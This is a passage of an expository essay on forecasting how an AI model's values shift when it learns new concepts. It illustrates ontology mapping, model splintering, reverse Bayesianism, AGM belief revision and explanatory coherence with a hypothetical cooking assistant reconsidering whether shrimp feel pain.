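The right end keeps its score of 1, which fits de Blanc's intuition about what the agent should do. De Blanc allows that someone might, at a stretch, favor the place one step from the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected. The result is less clear-cut for an agent that wanted the third place, because the new middle place is worth about half as much as the fourth.

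De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the old places, which return to themselves at least 85% of the time, but the new middle place does so only 28% of the time because the old model has nothing that corresponds to it. This loss could be a sign that a new concept doesn't fit the old ones, even when the goal translates well.

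De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The program used hill climbing, which meant starting from random maps and repeatedly making small improvements, and it got stuck at several different solutions. The published map is the best of 10 runs. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) calls the paper a preliminary attempt and says that much work remains to determine when a model's answer stays the same after its number of variables changes.

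A forecaster also can't assume that a trained network would translate its values like this. Suppose the cooking assistant's old model has two kinds of animal, those that suffer and those with only reflexes, and that boiling one alive scores −1 for the first kind and 0 for the second. If φ maps shrimp to the first kind with probability 0.6, boiling a shrimp alive scores −0.6, so V1 would carry over to shrimp with less weight. But the map depends only on how states respond to actions and what the agent observes. If felt pain and reflex lead to exactly the same behavior, de Blanc's method can't determine which one a shrimp has.

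### Why an old concept can have several continuations

Armstrong's work on model splintering starts from this kind of ambiguity. Armstrong describes a model as a set of features F, a set of environments E in which the model is supposed to work, and probabilities Q that let an agent predict some features from others. A refined model may have more features, such as shape as well as color. A map q links each refined environment to an old one by ignoring the extra detail. If R is the reward function in the old model, then a new reward function R* is a "refactoring" of R if

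R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every refined environment e that corresponds to an old one. In other words, the new goal must agree with the old one wherever the old one applied. The goal splinters if it has no single natural refactoring, either because several disagree about new cases or because there is none.

For example, a robot might earn a point for each red object in a factory. Every red object it has seen is a smooth cube, and every blue one is a furry egg. Counting red things, cubes or smooth things gives the same total, as does any weighted average of the three. Then the robot encounters a furry red cube. Its past rewards fit all these rules equally well, so they don't determine whether it should count the new object. Learning finer distinctions doesn't always create this ambiguity. If the robot merely learns to distinguish red from reddish purple, and all the reddish-purple objects are smooth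 cubes too, there is an obvious way to extend the old goal.

Without the word "natural" in this definition, "count every red object except that one" would also be a refactoring, and any new detail would splinter the goal. Armstrong suggests judging naturalness by simplicity and by how much error people will tolerate, but doesn't give a precise measure. A forecaster also has to guess what will be natural for the system, which may not be what is natural for a person.

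Armstrong also shows that the order of learning can matter. Suppose the robot encounters red eggs while color is the only feature it recognizes. It counts them, and when it later learns about shape, its goal is clearly about color. A robot that learns about shape before it encounters a red egg could take its goal to be about either color or shape. Two assistants might therefore start with the same values, end up with the same concepts, and still value different things.

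Armstrong calls extending a concept into a new model "concept extrapolation". People have had to do this with honor, which once seemed a single thing and has since splintered into reputation, personal integrity, chastity and more. Armstrong expects happiness to splinter too. Happy people generally have friends, memories and a sense of who they are, and it isn't clear whether a being without a lasting identity could be happy. Armstrong thinks the answer will be partly a choice, although some answers are clearly bad, such as counting statues of happy people as happy. Armstrong advises designers to make an AI ask people or act cautiously when its goal splinters. A forecaster should list the plausible ways to extend the concept and give each a probability.

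New concepts can make similar values diverge or different values converge. In *Science-informed normativity*, Ngo imagines two people who try hard to avoid coercing others. Both come to think of their minds as groups of subagents that care about different things, such as career, relationships and morality. One decides that making oneself feel guilty is a form of coercion and tries to stop, while the other still cares only about coercing other people. Ngo also imagines an egoist who accepts the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The egoist may start to care about people who are "partially them", and so move closer to a utilitarian who cares about everyone's pleasure.

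### Keeping the old proportions

A new concept also changes how likely a system thinks its old possibilities are. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out possibilities, and the remaining ones grow in proportion. Karni and Vierø run this in reverse. When a new possibility appears, the old ones shrink in proportion to make room for it. If A and B are two incompatible old possibilities, P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then

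P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose the cooking assistant is 80% confident that shrimp guard their wounds by reflex, and 20% confident that they are just cleaning themselves. It then considers pain as an explanation for the first time and gives it a probability of 50%. Under the rule, reflex should fall to 40% and cleaning to 10%, which keeps their ratio at four to one. The rule doesn't determine how much probability pain should get.

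Karni and Vierø write that their theory can partly predict what people will do when something unforeseen happens, which makes it unusually relevant to forecasting. However, it predicts changes in choices by assuming that the underlying values stay fixed. Under their axiom of invariant risk preferences, a person's ranking of gambles over familiar outcomes doesn't depend on which acts are under consideration. Their example is syphilis, which Europeans encountered after the discovery of the New World. This new possible consequence of sex could change which acts people preferred, but under the axiom it would not change how they ranked the consequences they already knew about. The theory is therefore a good baseline for forecasting that a value will carry over, but it can't predict that a value will split or disappear.

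Even as a rule for beliefs, it has counterexamples. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party, which hadn't occurred to the person. The person now reasonably considers an affair less likely relative to the two being warm friends, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed.

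The rule can fail even if a new concept only subdivides old possibilities. In another of their examples, a moviegoer with poor French and German realizes that a foreign film's dialogue can be easy or hard to follow. The moviegoer expects easy dialogue because they think the cinema's owner is simple-minded. They associate easy dialogue with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy. "Sentient" also subdivides a familiar category, so this kind of failure could easily affect the cooking assistant.

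Defenders of the rule could say that these cases involve two steps, first becoming aware of a possibility and then learning something from it, and that the rule governs only the first. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the steps that would explain the second one. They accept that the rule may work in restricted settings, such as when scientists add a theory incompatible with all the existing ones. But they conclude that no general method can separate the beliefs a new concept affects from those it doesn't.

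*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) raises a different difficulty with two examples. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then you realize there may be another tenant. You might naturally lower both probabilities, perhaps to 0.4 each, and give 0.2 to the other tenant. In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You think that tails always shows a lion, then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5, and the lion and Stonehenge should share the other half.

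Both examples begin with two equally likely possibilities and add a third that belongs with one of them. No rule that uses only this structure can give the right answer in both. The examples differ because you know the coin is fair, and learning about its design gives you no reason to doubt that. Mahtani concludes that a theory of growing awareness must take into account people's dispositions toward possibilities they haven't yet considered.

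More recent work tries to repair the theory. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) divides the change in belief into two stages, and argues that philosophers need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before they can say how probabilities should extend to it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalize the original model so that a discovery can also rule out states that a person once thought possible. Mahtani's examples suggest that a forecaster should record which of the system's beliefs are anchored, like the belief that the coin is fair, as well as how probable the system thinks each belief is.

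### Do values change, or do people only restate them?

Karni and Vierø assume that values survive new concepts, but Ngo and Ruthenis disagree about whether they do. Ngo doubts it because human values grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, and such rules tend to use rough concepts that don't hold up well once people understand the world better. Ruthenis answers by describing three positions a person who loses a concept might be in. A believer who faces evidence against God may care about faith for its own sake, and so refuse to change their mind. They may have cared about something that came with faith, such as a sense of purpose, and now pursue that directly. Or faith may have been a means to something else they valued, and they can drop it without losing anything they cared about in itself. Ruthenis would say the underlying value stays the same in all three cases.

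In another exchange, Ruthenis imagines someone who wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute, and argues that learning what the rest of the machine does would not change this wish. Ngo disagrees, because the person might come to care about whichever gear drives the piston, and not mind if someone swaps the original for a copy. Ruthenis replies that this person has learned what they valued all along. Ngo partly agrees. He accepts that a value won't change if the concept behind it is accurate and no other value conflicts with it, but adds that every agent's concepts are incomplete and that agents also have reasons to simplify their values (value systematization).

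Each side can usually describe a change in its own terms after it has happened. If the cooking assistant ends up caring about felt suffering, Ruthenis can say that it always cared about this, and Ngo can say that "pain" lost its old sense and the assistant had to choose a new one. To test which view is right, researchers would have to find out what the assistant values before it learns the new concept.

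They could do this with cases the assistant already understands. Suppose it can protect only one of two dogs: one that feels pain but can't react because a drug has paralyzed it, or one under anesthetic whose leg still jerks away from a needle. If the assistant consistently protects the paralyzed dog, Ruthenis's view predicts that V1 will follow felt suffering when "pain" splits. The researchers could then teach many identical copies of the assistant the concept "sentient animal", varying the wording and order of the lessons. If V1 follows felt suffering in nearly all of them, the assistant has restated a value it already had.

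The result would favor Ngo if some copies attach V1 to felt suffering, others attach it to the body's response to injury, and others stop using it. The copies were identical before the lessons, so Ruthenis couldn't explain the differences by saying they started with different hidden values. Ruthenis could still say that some copies had misunderstood what their shared value implies, but then giving all of them the same further facts about shrimp should bring them back into agreement. If they understood the facts equally well and still disagreed, the old value had not determined the new one.

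## Forecasting with the AGM logic of belief revision

To use the AGM theory, a forecaster writes down what a system accepts as a set of sentences, adds a new one and works out which old ones the system must drop to stay consistent. The cooking assistant must give up either its view about boiling shrimp or its view about needless pain. Predicting which one it gives up requires information about the assistant beyond the logic.

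Before they worked with Gärdenfors, Alchourrón and Makinson studied how legal codes change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces AGM partly to attempts to formalize changes in norms. Applying the theory to values is therefore more natural than the name "belief revision" suggests.

### Belief sets and belief bases

In AGM, a belief set K includes everything that follows logically from its members. If Cn(K) stands for the consequences of K, then K = Cn(K). Nobody works out all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read a belief set as what a person is committed to believing. Three operations change it:

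- Contraction, K÷p, removes p.
- Expansion, K+p, adds p and whatever then follows, so K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Revision, K∗p, adds p and removes enough to keep the result consistent.

Contraction is the difficult one, because p may follow from other beliefs, and there is usually more than one way to stop it from following. A remainder is a subset of K that doesn't imply p and is as large as possible, so that putting back any missing sentence would make p follow again. K⊥p is the set of all remainders. A selection function γ picks the best of them, and the agent keeps only the sentences that all the chosen remainders share:

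K÷p = ⋂γ(K⊥p)

This is partial meet contraction. At one extreme γ always picks a single remainder, and at the other ("full meet") it picks them all. Revision then takes two steps. The agent removes the negation of the new sentence, which makes room for it, and then adds the sentence. This is the Levi identity:

K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p

A belief base is a shorter list that contains only the sentences an agent believes independently of its other beliefs. The agent's other beliefs follow from these, and it gives them up when it loses the sentences that support them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's base contains these two beliefs. Bob's contains the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy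 if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. A forecaster who had recorded only the two beliefs they shared could not have predicted this difference.

### The six postulates

AGM requires every revision to satisfy six basic postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
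| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The agent accepts the new sentence |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | The agent adds nothing except what follows from the new sentence and the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, the agent just adds it |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K∗p | The agent never ends up with a contradiction unless the new sentence is one |
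| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K∗p = K∗q | Rewording the new sentence makes no difference |

An operation satisfies all six postulates exactly when some partial meet contraction produces it through the Levi identity. However, the postulates are weak enough to let an agent respond to any contradiction by discarding everything it believed except the new sentence and its consequences. The cooking assistant could learn that shrimp may feel pain, lose its unrelated beliefs about how to boil an egg, and still satisfy every postulate. Rohit Parikh and other logicians have proposed extra conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

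### Entrenchment

Entrenchment supplies most of what the postulates leave out. Write p ≤ q if p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q if it is less entrenched. The ordering has to respect logic. If p implies q, then p ≤ q, because nobody can consistently give up q and keep p. A conjunction is as entrenched as its weaker half. Sentences the agent doesn't believe are at the bottom, and only logical truths are at the very top. Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, gives the rule for what a revision keeps:

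K∗p = Cn({q : ¬p < q} ∪ {p})

The agent keeps every belief that is more entrenched than the negation of the new sentence, adds the new sentence, and draws the consequences. In Huber's example, Sophia believes that Wednesday will be sunny, believes more firmly that Tuesday will be rainy, and believes most firmly that weather forecasts are always reliable. She then learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days. She can't keep believing both that Wednesday will be sunny and that forecasts are always reliable, so she gives up the less firmly held belief and expects rain on Wednesday.

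Any ordering of this kind produces a revision that satisfies the six postulates and two further ones about conjunctions. Conversely, every revision that satisfies all eight comes from some such ordering. Someone testing AGM after the fact could therefore find an ordering to explain any single revision that fits the postulates. AGM makes a falsifiable forecast only if the forecaster measures entrenchment beforehand.

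Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain the ordering. Gärdenfors proposed that people give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, so they usually keep laws of nature over single facts. For a language model, the graded stability that Dies and colleagues measured is a possible substitute, though they measured it only for facts. Almeida and Casals also warn that exact AGM revision can be impractically slow for large sets of beliefs, but the cooking assistant has few enough beliefs to revise by hand.

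### Revising the cooking assistant

The assistant's base consists of V1 (causing needless pain is wrong), V2 (boiling shrimp alive is acceptable), H2 (shrimp have only reflexes) and E (shrimp guard their wounds). With the concept "sentient animal" come H1 (shrimp may feel pain), W (boiling shrimp alive is wrong) and three rules:

- R1: H2 excludes H1.
- R2: H1 and V1 together give W.
- R3: W excludes V2.

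R2 assumes that the pain is needless. Once the forecaster adds these rules, the base implies that H1 is false through two arguments. One uses H2 and R1. The other uses the assistant's values. If causing needless pain is wrong and boiling shrimp alive is acceptable, then shrimp can't feel pain. That seems a bad reason to believe something about shrimp, but it counts in the logic like any other argument. To accept H1, the assistant has to give up at least one premise of each argument.

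If the forecaster protects the rules from removal because they define the new concept, the forecaster must remove H2 and either V1 or V2. This leaves two remainders.

| Remainder | What follows once the assistant adds H1 |
|---|---|
| V1, E, R1, R2, R3 | Boiling shrimp alive is wrong |
| V2, E, R1, R2, R3 | Causing needless pain is not always wrong |

The postulates allow the assistant to drop one value or both. If V1 is more entrenched than V2, as their invented prior strengths of 0.5 and 0.3 suggest, the assistant keeps V1, applies it to shrimp and drops V2. If the two are tied and the selection function picks both remainders, the assistant loses both values. Full-meet revision always drops both. Rienstra, van der Torre and Yu (2025), in *Reasoning Alignment for Agentic AI*, use full-meet revision as an example of a revision that an AI agent could explain step by step. It makes a poor forecast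 here, because an assistant seems unlikely to stop having any view on needless pain after reading about shrimp.

Protecting the rules also excludes some outcomes. Without protection, there are eight remainders, because the assistant can break the argument from H2 by dropping H2 or R1, and the argument from its values by dropping V1, V2, R2 or R3. An assistant that drops R2 accepts that shrimp may feel pain but doesn't apply V1 to them. V1 could split this way, leaving the assistant caring about some kinds of pain and not others.

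The entrenchment of H2 also matters. H2 and R1 together imply that H1 is false, so "H1 is false" must be at least as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two. If the assistant holds both H2 and R1 more firmly than V1, then V1 is below the cutoff in Huber's rule, and the rule removes it along with V2. The rule keeps V1 only if "if shrimp may feel pain, causing needless pain is wrong" is above the cutoff. This looks like a side effect of ranking every sentence on one scale, and comparing the two remainders directly avoids it. But a forecaster who uses Huber's rule should ask the assistant about that conditional as well as about V1.

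The result also depends on why the assistant accepts V2. If its only reason is that shrimp have only reflexes, it resembles Bob, and its base should contain the rule "if H2, then V2" instead of V2 itself. Removing H2 then breaks both arguments. If the rules are protected, the only remainder keeps V1 and loses V2, however entrenched V2 seemed. Finding out which beliefs a value depends on may therefore be more useful than finding out how firmly the system holds it.

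Pollock and Gillies make a more general form of this criticism in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*. They argue that a theory of how people should revise their beliefs must consider the arguments that support each belief, as well as the beliefs themselves and the logical relations between them. For example, someone sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red. They then learn that a red light is shining on it, which can make things look red when they aren't. This doesn't contradict the belief that the object is red, so under Vacuity the person should add the new information and keep that belief. Pollock and Gillies would say that the person has lost their reason for believing the object is red. Similarly, the cooking assistant might accept H1 because of a study and then learn that the study's method was faulty.

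A forecaster could get the right answer by adding a sentence such as "the study's method was sound" to the base and deriving H1 from it, but this works only for problems the forecaster anticipated.

### When the system rejects the new belief

The Success postulate guarantees that the assistant accepts H1, so basic AGM can't predict that the assistant will reject H1 and keep both values. Logicians have long regarded Success as the most doubtful of the six postulates, and they have developed several kinds of "non-prioritized" revision that drop it.

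In semi-revision, the agent adds the new sentence to its base and then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some of the old ones. With the rules protected, the assistant has three options: drop H1, drop H2 and V1, or drop H2 and V2. If all the sentences were equally entrenched, an assistant that gave up as few as possible would reject H1, because accepting it would mean dropping two sentences instead of one.

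In Makinson's screened revision, the agent instead has core beliefs that it never gives up, and it accepts a new sentence only if the sentence is consistent with them. If the assistant's core consists of V1 and the rules, it accepts H1 and gives up V2. If V2 is also in the core, the assistant rejects H1. In selective revision, the agent can accept just part of what it hears. For example, an assistant that reads that shrimp and crabs may feel pain might believe this only about crabs.

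Each of these methods requires extra information from the forecaster, such as a list of core beliefs. A simpler solution is to forecast separately whether the assistant will accept H1 and what will happen to its values if it does. Basic AGM can still provide the second forecast.

### Taking a belief back

The most disputed postulate in AGM concerns contraction. Recovery requires that an agent who removes p and then adds it again gets back everything it lost:

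K ⊆ (K÷p)+p

In the standard counterexample to Recovery, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells them that she did have a child. Under Recovery, they should once again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only source for that was the novel. Partial meet contraction on a belief base doesn't satisfy Recovery, so it avoids this result.

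The objection to Recovery has little effect on a forecast of a single revision. Pollock and Gillies restate a theorem from the original theory, which shows that the Levi identity can produce a revision that satisfies the six postulates even if the contraction doesn't satisfy Recovery. The objection matters more if the system later reverses the revision.

AGM also doesn't specify how to revise beliefs repeatedly. Before Sophia hears the forecast, she has a belief set and an entrenchment ordering. Afterward, AGM gives her a new belief set but no new ordering. When Tuesday turns out sunny after all, she has to conclude either that she misheard the forecast or that forecasts aren't always reliable, and AGM doesn't determine which. An AI system that reads thousands of documents would run into this problem immediately.

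Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl (1997) added four postulates that limit how the ordering can change. Under one of them, if q contradicts p, then learning p and later q has the same result as learning only q:

(K∗p)∗q = K∗q

Once the rules are in place, the cooking assistant believes that H1 is false. Suppose it then learns H1, drops V2, and later learns that H1 was false after all. Under this postulate, it should end up exactly where it started, approving of boiling shrimp alive. Revision on a belief base predicts that V2 will stay deleted, because learning that H1 is false doesn't put it back. If the assistant had accepted V2 only because of H2, V2 would return if H2 did. Researchers could test these predictions by teaching a model a belief and then retracting it. Logicians disagree about whether Darwiche and Pearl's postulates are right even for ideal reasoners, so a failed prediction might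 count against the postulate and not against the whole approach.

### Learning from many observations

An agent that changes its beliefs as little as possible after each observation can fail to learn something quite simple over a series of observations. Minimal change may therefore be a less safe assumption than it sounds when predicting how a system will respond to new information.

*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that rank possible states of the world by plausibility and believe whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. In minimal revision, an agent that observes p moves the most plausible states where p is true to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. The paper compares this with conditioning, which eliminates every state where p is false, and with lexicographic revision, which moves every state where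 p is true above every state where p is false.

Their counterexample has three states and two possible observations. To put it in terms of shrimp, suppose they only guard their wounds, only give up food to avoid injury, or do both, and the assistant reads only about things shrimp do. It starts out ranking "both" as least likely. When it reads that shrimp guard their wounds, it moves "only guard wounds" to the top, and when it reads that they give up food, it moves "only give up food" to the top. It can alternate forever without concluding that shrimp do both. Ranking "both" higher at the start doesn't help, because then the assistant could never settle on "only guard wounds" if that were true. An agent that uses conditioning concludes that shrimp do both after one report of each kind.

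This matters for the assistant because several signs together define "sentient animal". An assistant that revised its beliefs minimally might come to believe that shrimp show each sign as it read about that sign, but never apply the concept to them.

Baccini and colleagues also show that an agent using minimal revision can learn the truth if it starts with all states equally plausible and each state has some finite set of observations that no other state shares. Every state has such a set when there are finitely many states and the agent can observe that something is false as well as that it is true.

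These guarantees can fail if some observations are wrong, even if correct ones follow. Suppose shrimp guard their wounds but don't give up food, and the assistant starts with no opinion on either. It reads, in order, that they give up food, that they don't guard their wounds, and that they do guard them. After that, it reads only that they don't give up food. Minimal revision leaves the assistant permanently undecided about whether shrimp guard their wounds, although it has read the right answer. Conditioning does worse, since a single false report permanently rules out the truth. Lexicographic revision still works if the assistant reads only finitely many errors and eventually sees each one corrected.

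A forecaster therefore has to choose a policy for repeated revision as well as an entrenchment ordering, and the choice can determine whether the system ever accepts the new belief.

### A language that never changes

AGM works in a fixed language, so none of its operations adds a concept. Strößner (2021), in *Conceptual Learning and Local Incommensurability*, describes two worries about this. The first, named after Quine, is that a fixed language assumes some sentences are always true because of what their words mean. The second, named after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, is that people before and after a major change may have no common language, so there would be no single set of sentences to revise.

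In the example, the forecaster added the concept by hand before applying the logic, and this choice largely determined the result. Without R2, nothing connects H1 to the assistant's values, so the assistant gives up H2 and keeps both V1 and V2.

Strößner discusses two ways of adding concepts to formal theories of belief. Huber (2015) treats extending the language as a separate step that leaves factual beliefs unchanged, with any factual learning coming afterward. Jon Williamson (2003) thinks this is impossible because concepts come with beliefs. On his account, the agent first accepts the beliefs that come with the new concept, then stays as close to its old beliefs as the new ones allow, and otherwise remains as neutral as possible. Reverse Bayesianism is a related proposal for degrees of belief.

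Williamson's account fits the cooking assistant better, since R1, R2 and R3 are beliefs that come with "sentient animal". But a forecaster can't use it to predict which beliefs a particular system will acquire with the concept. One assistant might learn "sentient animal" as a biological term and acquire R1 but not R2, while another learns it from a book on animal ethics and acquires both.

### Whether values can be treated as beliefs

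So far V1 and V2 have been ordinary sentences, which works when two values contradict each other outright, as W and V2 do. But values often conflict without contradicting each other. An assistant can value both honesty and kindness even though some replies can't be both honest and kind, and a forecast that it will abandon one of these values would usually be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when norms conflict in a particular situation, people may have to ignore some of them, and that deciding which to ignore resembles deciding which beliefs to remove. However, someone who ignores a norm today may still follow it tomorrow. Logicians who have applied AGM to norms have found that it needs extensive changes.

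Sven Ove Hansson's alternative is to revise preferences, expressed in sentences such as "A is at least as good as B". Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, illustrates it with someone who prefers Afghan restaurants to Bangladeshi ones and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying two of the menus, they prefer Chinese to Afghan, so their preferences now form a circle and at least one more has to change. The order Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi reverses one other preference, and so does the order Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan. The order Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan reverses two, so a principle of minimal change rules it out. To decide between the first two, Hansson's model uses a list of preferences that the person should change last, which has a similar function to entrenchment.

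This comparison covers changes that start with a new preference, but the cooking assistant's change starts with a new belief. Richard Bradley's Bayesian model handles both by giving every outcome a probability and a score. When only the probabilities change, it recalculates the probability-weighted average of the scores. Suppose that boiling a shrimp alive scores −10 if shrimp feel pain and 1 if they don't. If the probability of pain rises from 5% to 50%, the average falls from 0.45 to −4.5, and the assistant stops approving of the recipe even though it cares about pain as much as before. Grüne-Yanoff objects that the model allows all three orders in the restaurant case, so it gives no guidance there.

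Even the logic of "or" may differ between beliefs and desires. *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change* points out that endorsing "A or B" as a desire can mean desiring both, as when someone would be happy with either tea or coffee, whereas believing "A or B" doesn't require believing both. The paper therefore replaces epistemic entrenchment with "hedonic entrenchment", which follows different rules.

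The philosopher David Lewis raised a deeper objection in 1988 and 1996. Lewis's target was the claim that desiring something is the same as believing it to be good. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate the argument as follows. Let P be an agent's degrees of belief, U(p) how strongly it desires p, and p° the statement that p is good. The claim is that

U(p) = P(p°)

Lewis adds a condition called invariance, that learning that p is true shouldn't change how much the agent desires p. Together they imply that learning p never changes the agent's belief that p is good:

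P(p° | p) = P(p°)

Ordinary learning can break this equation. Suppose an agent gives "the restaurant will stop boiling shrimp alive" a probability of 0.5 and "it would be good if it did" a probability of 0.6, and treats the two as independent. It then learns that they aren't both true. Its probability that stopping would be good falls to about 0.43, but its probability that stopping would be good given that the restaurant does stop falls to 0. Either the claim or invariance must therefore be rejected, and Lewis rejected the claim.

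Bradley and List reply that the agent in such cases has learned something that mixes facts with values. They describe each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and set its probability to the product of the two states' probabilities. Learning a pure fact then never changes a purely evaluative belief, and the claim is consistent with invariance for purely factual statements whose goodness is a purely evaluative matter. Bradley and List see no reason to expect invariance when facts and values are correlated, since learning that something is true may then be evidence about whether it is good.

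Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, show that invariance is inconsistent with the decision theory Lewis assumed, although some versions of the claim fail even without invariance. They also mention John Collins's (1988) result that a version of the claim without degrees of belief conflicts with plausible constraints on belief revision. So the problem affects logics like AGM too, at least for a forecaster who identifies a system's desires with its beliefs about what is good. A forecaster can avoid this by using AGM only to predict which value statements the system will endorse, and checking separately whether its choices follow them.

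Bradley and List's separation of facts from values also leads to a different forecast. If V1 is a pure value and H1 a pure fact, then learning H1 can't weaken V1, and only verdicts that depend on both, such as V2, can change. AGM allows a fact about shrimp to remove V1, which is missing from one of the two remainders. A forecaster who thinks facts can't overturn a system's basic principles would have to rank principles such as V1 above verdicts such as V2 in the entrenchment ordering.

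## Forecasting with explanatory coherence

Basic AGM always accepts a new belief and removes whatever contradicts it. In a coherence model, the reasoner weighs the new belief against the old ones and may reject it if accepting it would disrupt too much else. Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, developed this idea into a theory of how people accept and reject hypotheses in science and everyday life.

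### The seven principles

The original theory has seven principles. P and Q stand for any two statements, and "cohere" means "fit together".

| Principle | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | If P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P, and the same goes for conflict |
| Explanation | A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and with any other hypotheses that help to explain it. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are |
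| Analogy | Two analogous hypotheses cohere if they explain analogous things |
| Data priority | A statement that reports an observation is somewhat acceptable on its own |
| Contradiction | Statements that contradict each other conflict |
| Acceptability | How acceptable P is depends on how well it coheres with the other statements. P loses some acceptability if it explains only a few of the relevant observations and many remain unexplained |
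| System coherence | The coherence of a whole set of statements depends on the coherence of its pairs |

Most of the links come from the second principle. "Explains" has to mean more than "implies", because otherwise any two statements would cohere. If general relativity implies that the planets move as they do, then so does general relativity combined with today's baseball scores. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, uses this example and counts only explanations that scientists actually propose.

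Thagard later dropped the last principle and added one called competition. Under this principle, two hypotheses that explain the same thing conflict unless they have some explanatory connection. For example, the dinosaurs may have died out because a meteorite hit the Earth or because the sea level fell. Both could be true, but scientists generally treat these explanations as rivals.

### How ECHO works

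ECHO turns these principles into a network. Each statement becomes a unit with an activation between −1 (fully rejected) and 1 (fully accepted). If a user specifies that H1 and H2 together explain E1, ECHO creates three positive links: H1–E1, H2–E1 and H1–H2. Contradictions and rival explanations produce negative links. A special evidence unit, linked to every observation, always has an activation of 1. The other units usually start at 0. Activation then spreads from the evidence unit to the observations, then to the hypotheses that explain them, and so on.

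At each step, ECHO updates all the units at once:

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − d) + netⱼ(max − aⱼ(t)) if netⱼ > 0

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − d) + netⱼ(aⱼ(t) − min) otherwise

where

netⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ(t)

Here aⱼ(t) is the activation of unit j at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between units i and j. The net input, netⱼ, is the sum of the activations of the units linked to j, each multiplied by the weight of its link. The decay rate d pulls every activation toward 0, max is 1, and min is −1. Thagard's default settings are 0.04 for a positive link, −0.06 for a negative link, and 0.05 for decay.

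For example, suppose a hypothesis has an activation of 0.2, the observation it explains has 0.5, and its rival has 0.1. The hypothesis's net input is 0.04 × 0.5 − 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.014, so its new activation is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.014 × 0.8 = 0.2012. The net input adds only slightly more than decay removes. If the rival's activation later becomes negative, the negative link will increase the hypothesis's net input, because a negative weight times a negative activation is positive.

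A drop in activation can also spread along positive links, so a hypothesis that coheres with a rejected one tends to be rejected too. Thagard notes that theories therefore tend to be accepted or rejected as a whole, as they usually have been in the history of science. If values behave the same way, a system that gives up one value may also give up others that cohere with it.

### Oxygen against phlogiston

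One case in Thagard's 1989 paper is Antoine Lavoisier's argument that burning things combine with oxygen from the air. In the older theory, they release a substance called phlogiston.

Thagard wrote the input by hand, following Lavoisier's attack on the phlogiston theory. It consisted of eight observations, six hypotheses for each theory, a list of which hypotheses explained which observations, and two contradictions between the theories. The observations included the heat and light that burning gives off, and the fact that a burned body gains exactly as much weight as the air it absorbs. The oxygen hypotheses explained seven of the eight observations, and the phlogiston hypotheses three. Only the phlogiston theory explained how one burning body can set fire to another. Given this input, ECHO accepted the oxygen theory and rejected the phlogiston theory.

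This is only weak evidence for ECHO, because counting the explained observations gives the same answer. Thagard also wrote ECHO's input knowing which theory had won. A defender of phlogiston would have written different input. For example, some defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, which would explain why metals get heavier as they lose it.

Counting might not be enough in harder cases. The philosopher Clark Glymour suggested in 1992 that a few simple equations could replace ECHO's calculations. Thagard and Verbeurgt report in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997) that Glymour's proposal gave unacceptable results, such as accepting some statements from Ptolemy's astronomy over those of Copernicus.

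### Coherence as a division in two

Thagard and Verbeurgt later separated the idea of coherence from the ECHO program. On their account, a reasoner divides a set of statements into an accepted set A and a rejected set R. A division satisfies a positive link if both statements end up in the same set, and a negative link if they end up in different sets. The coherence of a division is the total weight of the links it satisfies:

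W(A, R) = Σ wᵢⱼ over positive links within A or within R + Σ wᵢⱼ over negative links between A and R

The reasoner should choose the division with the highest W. ECHO's network is one way of looking for it.

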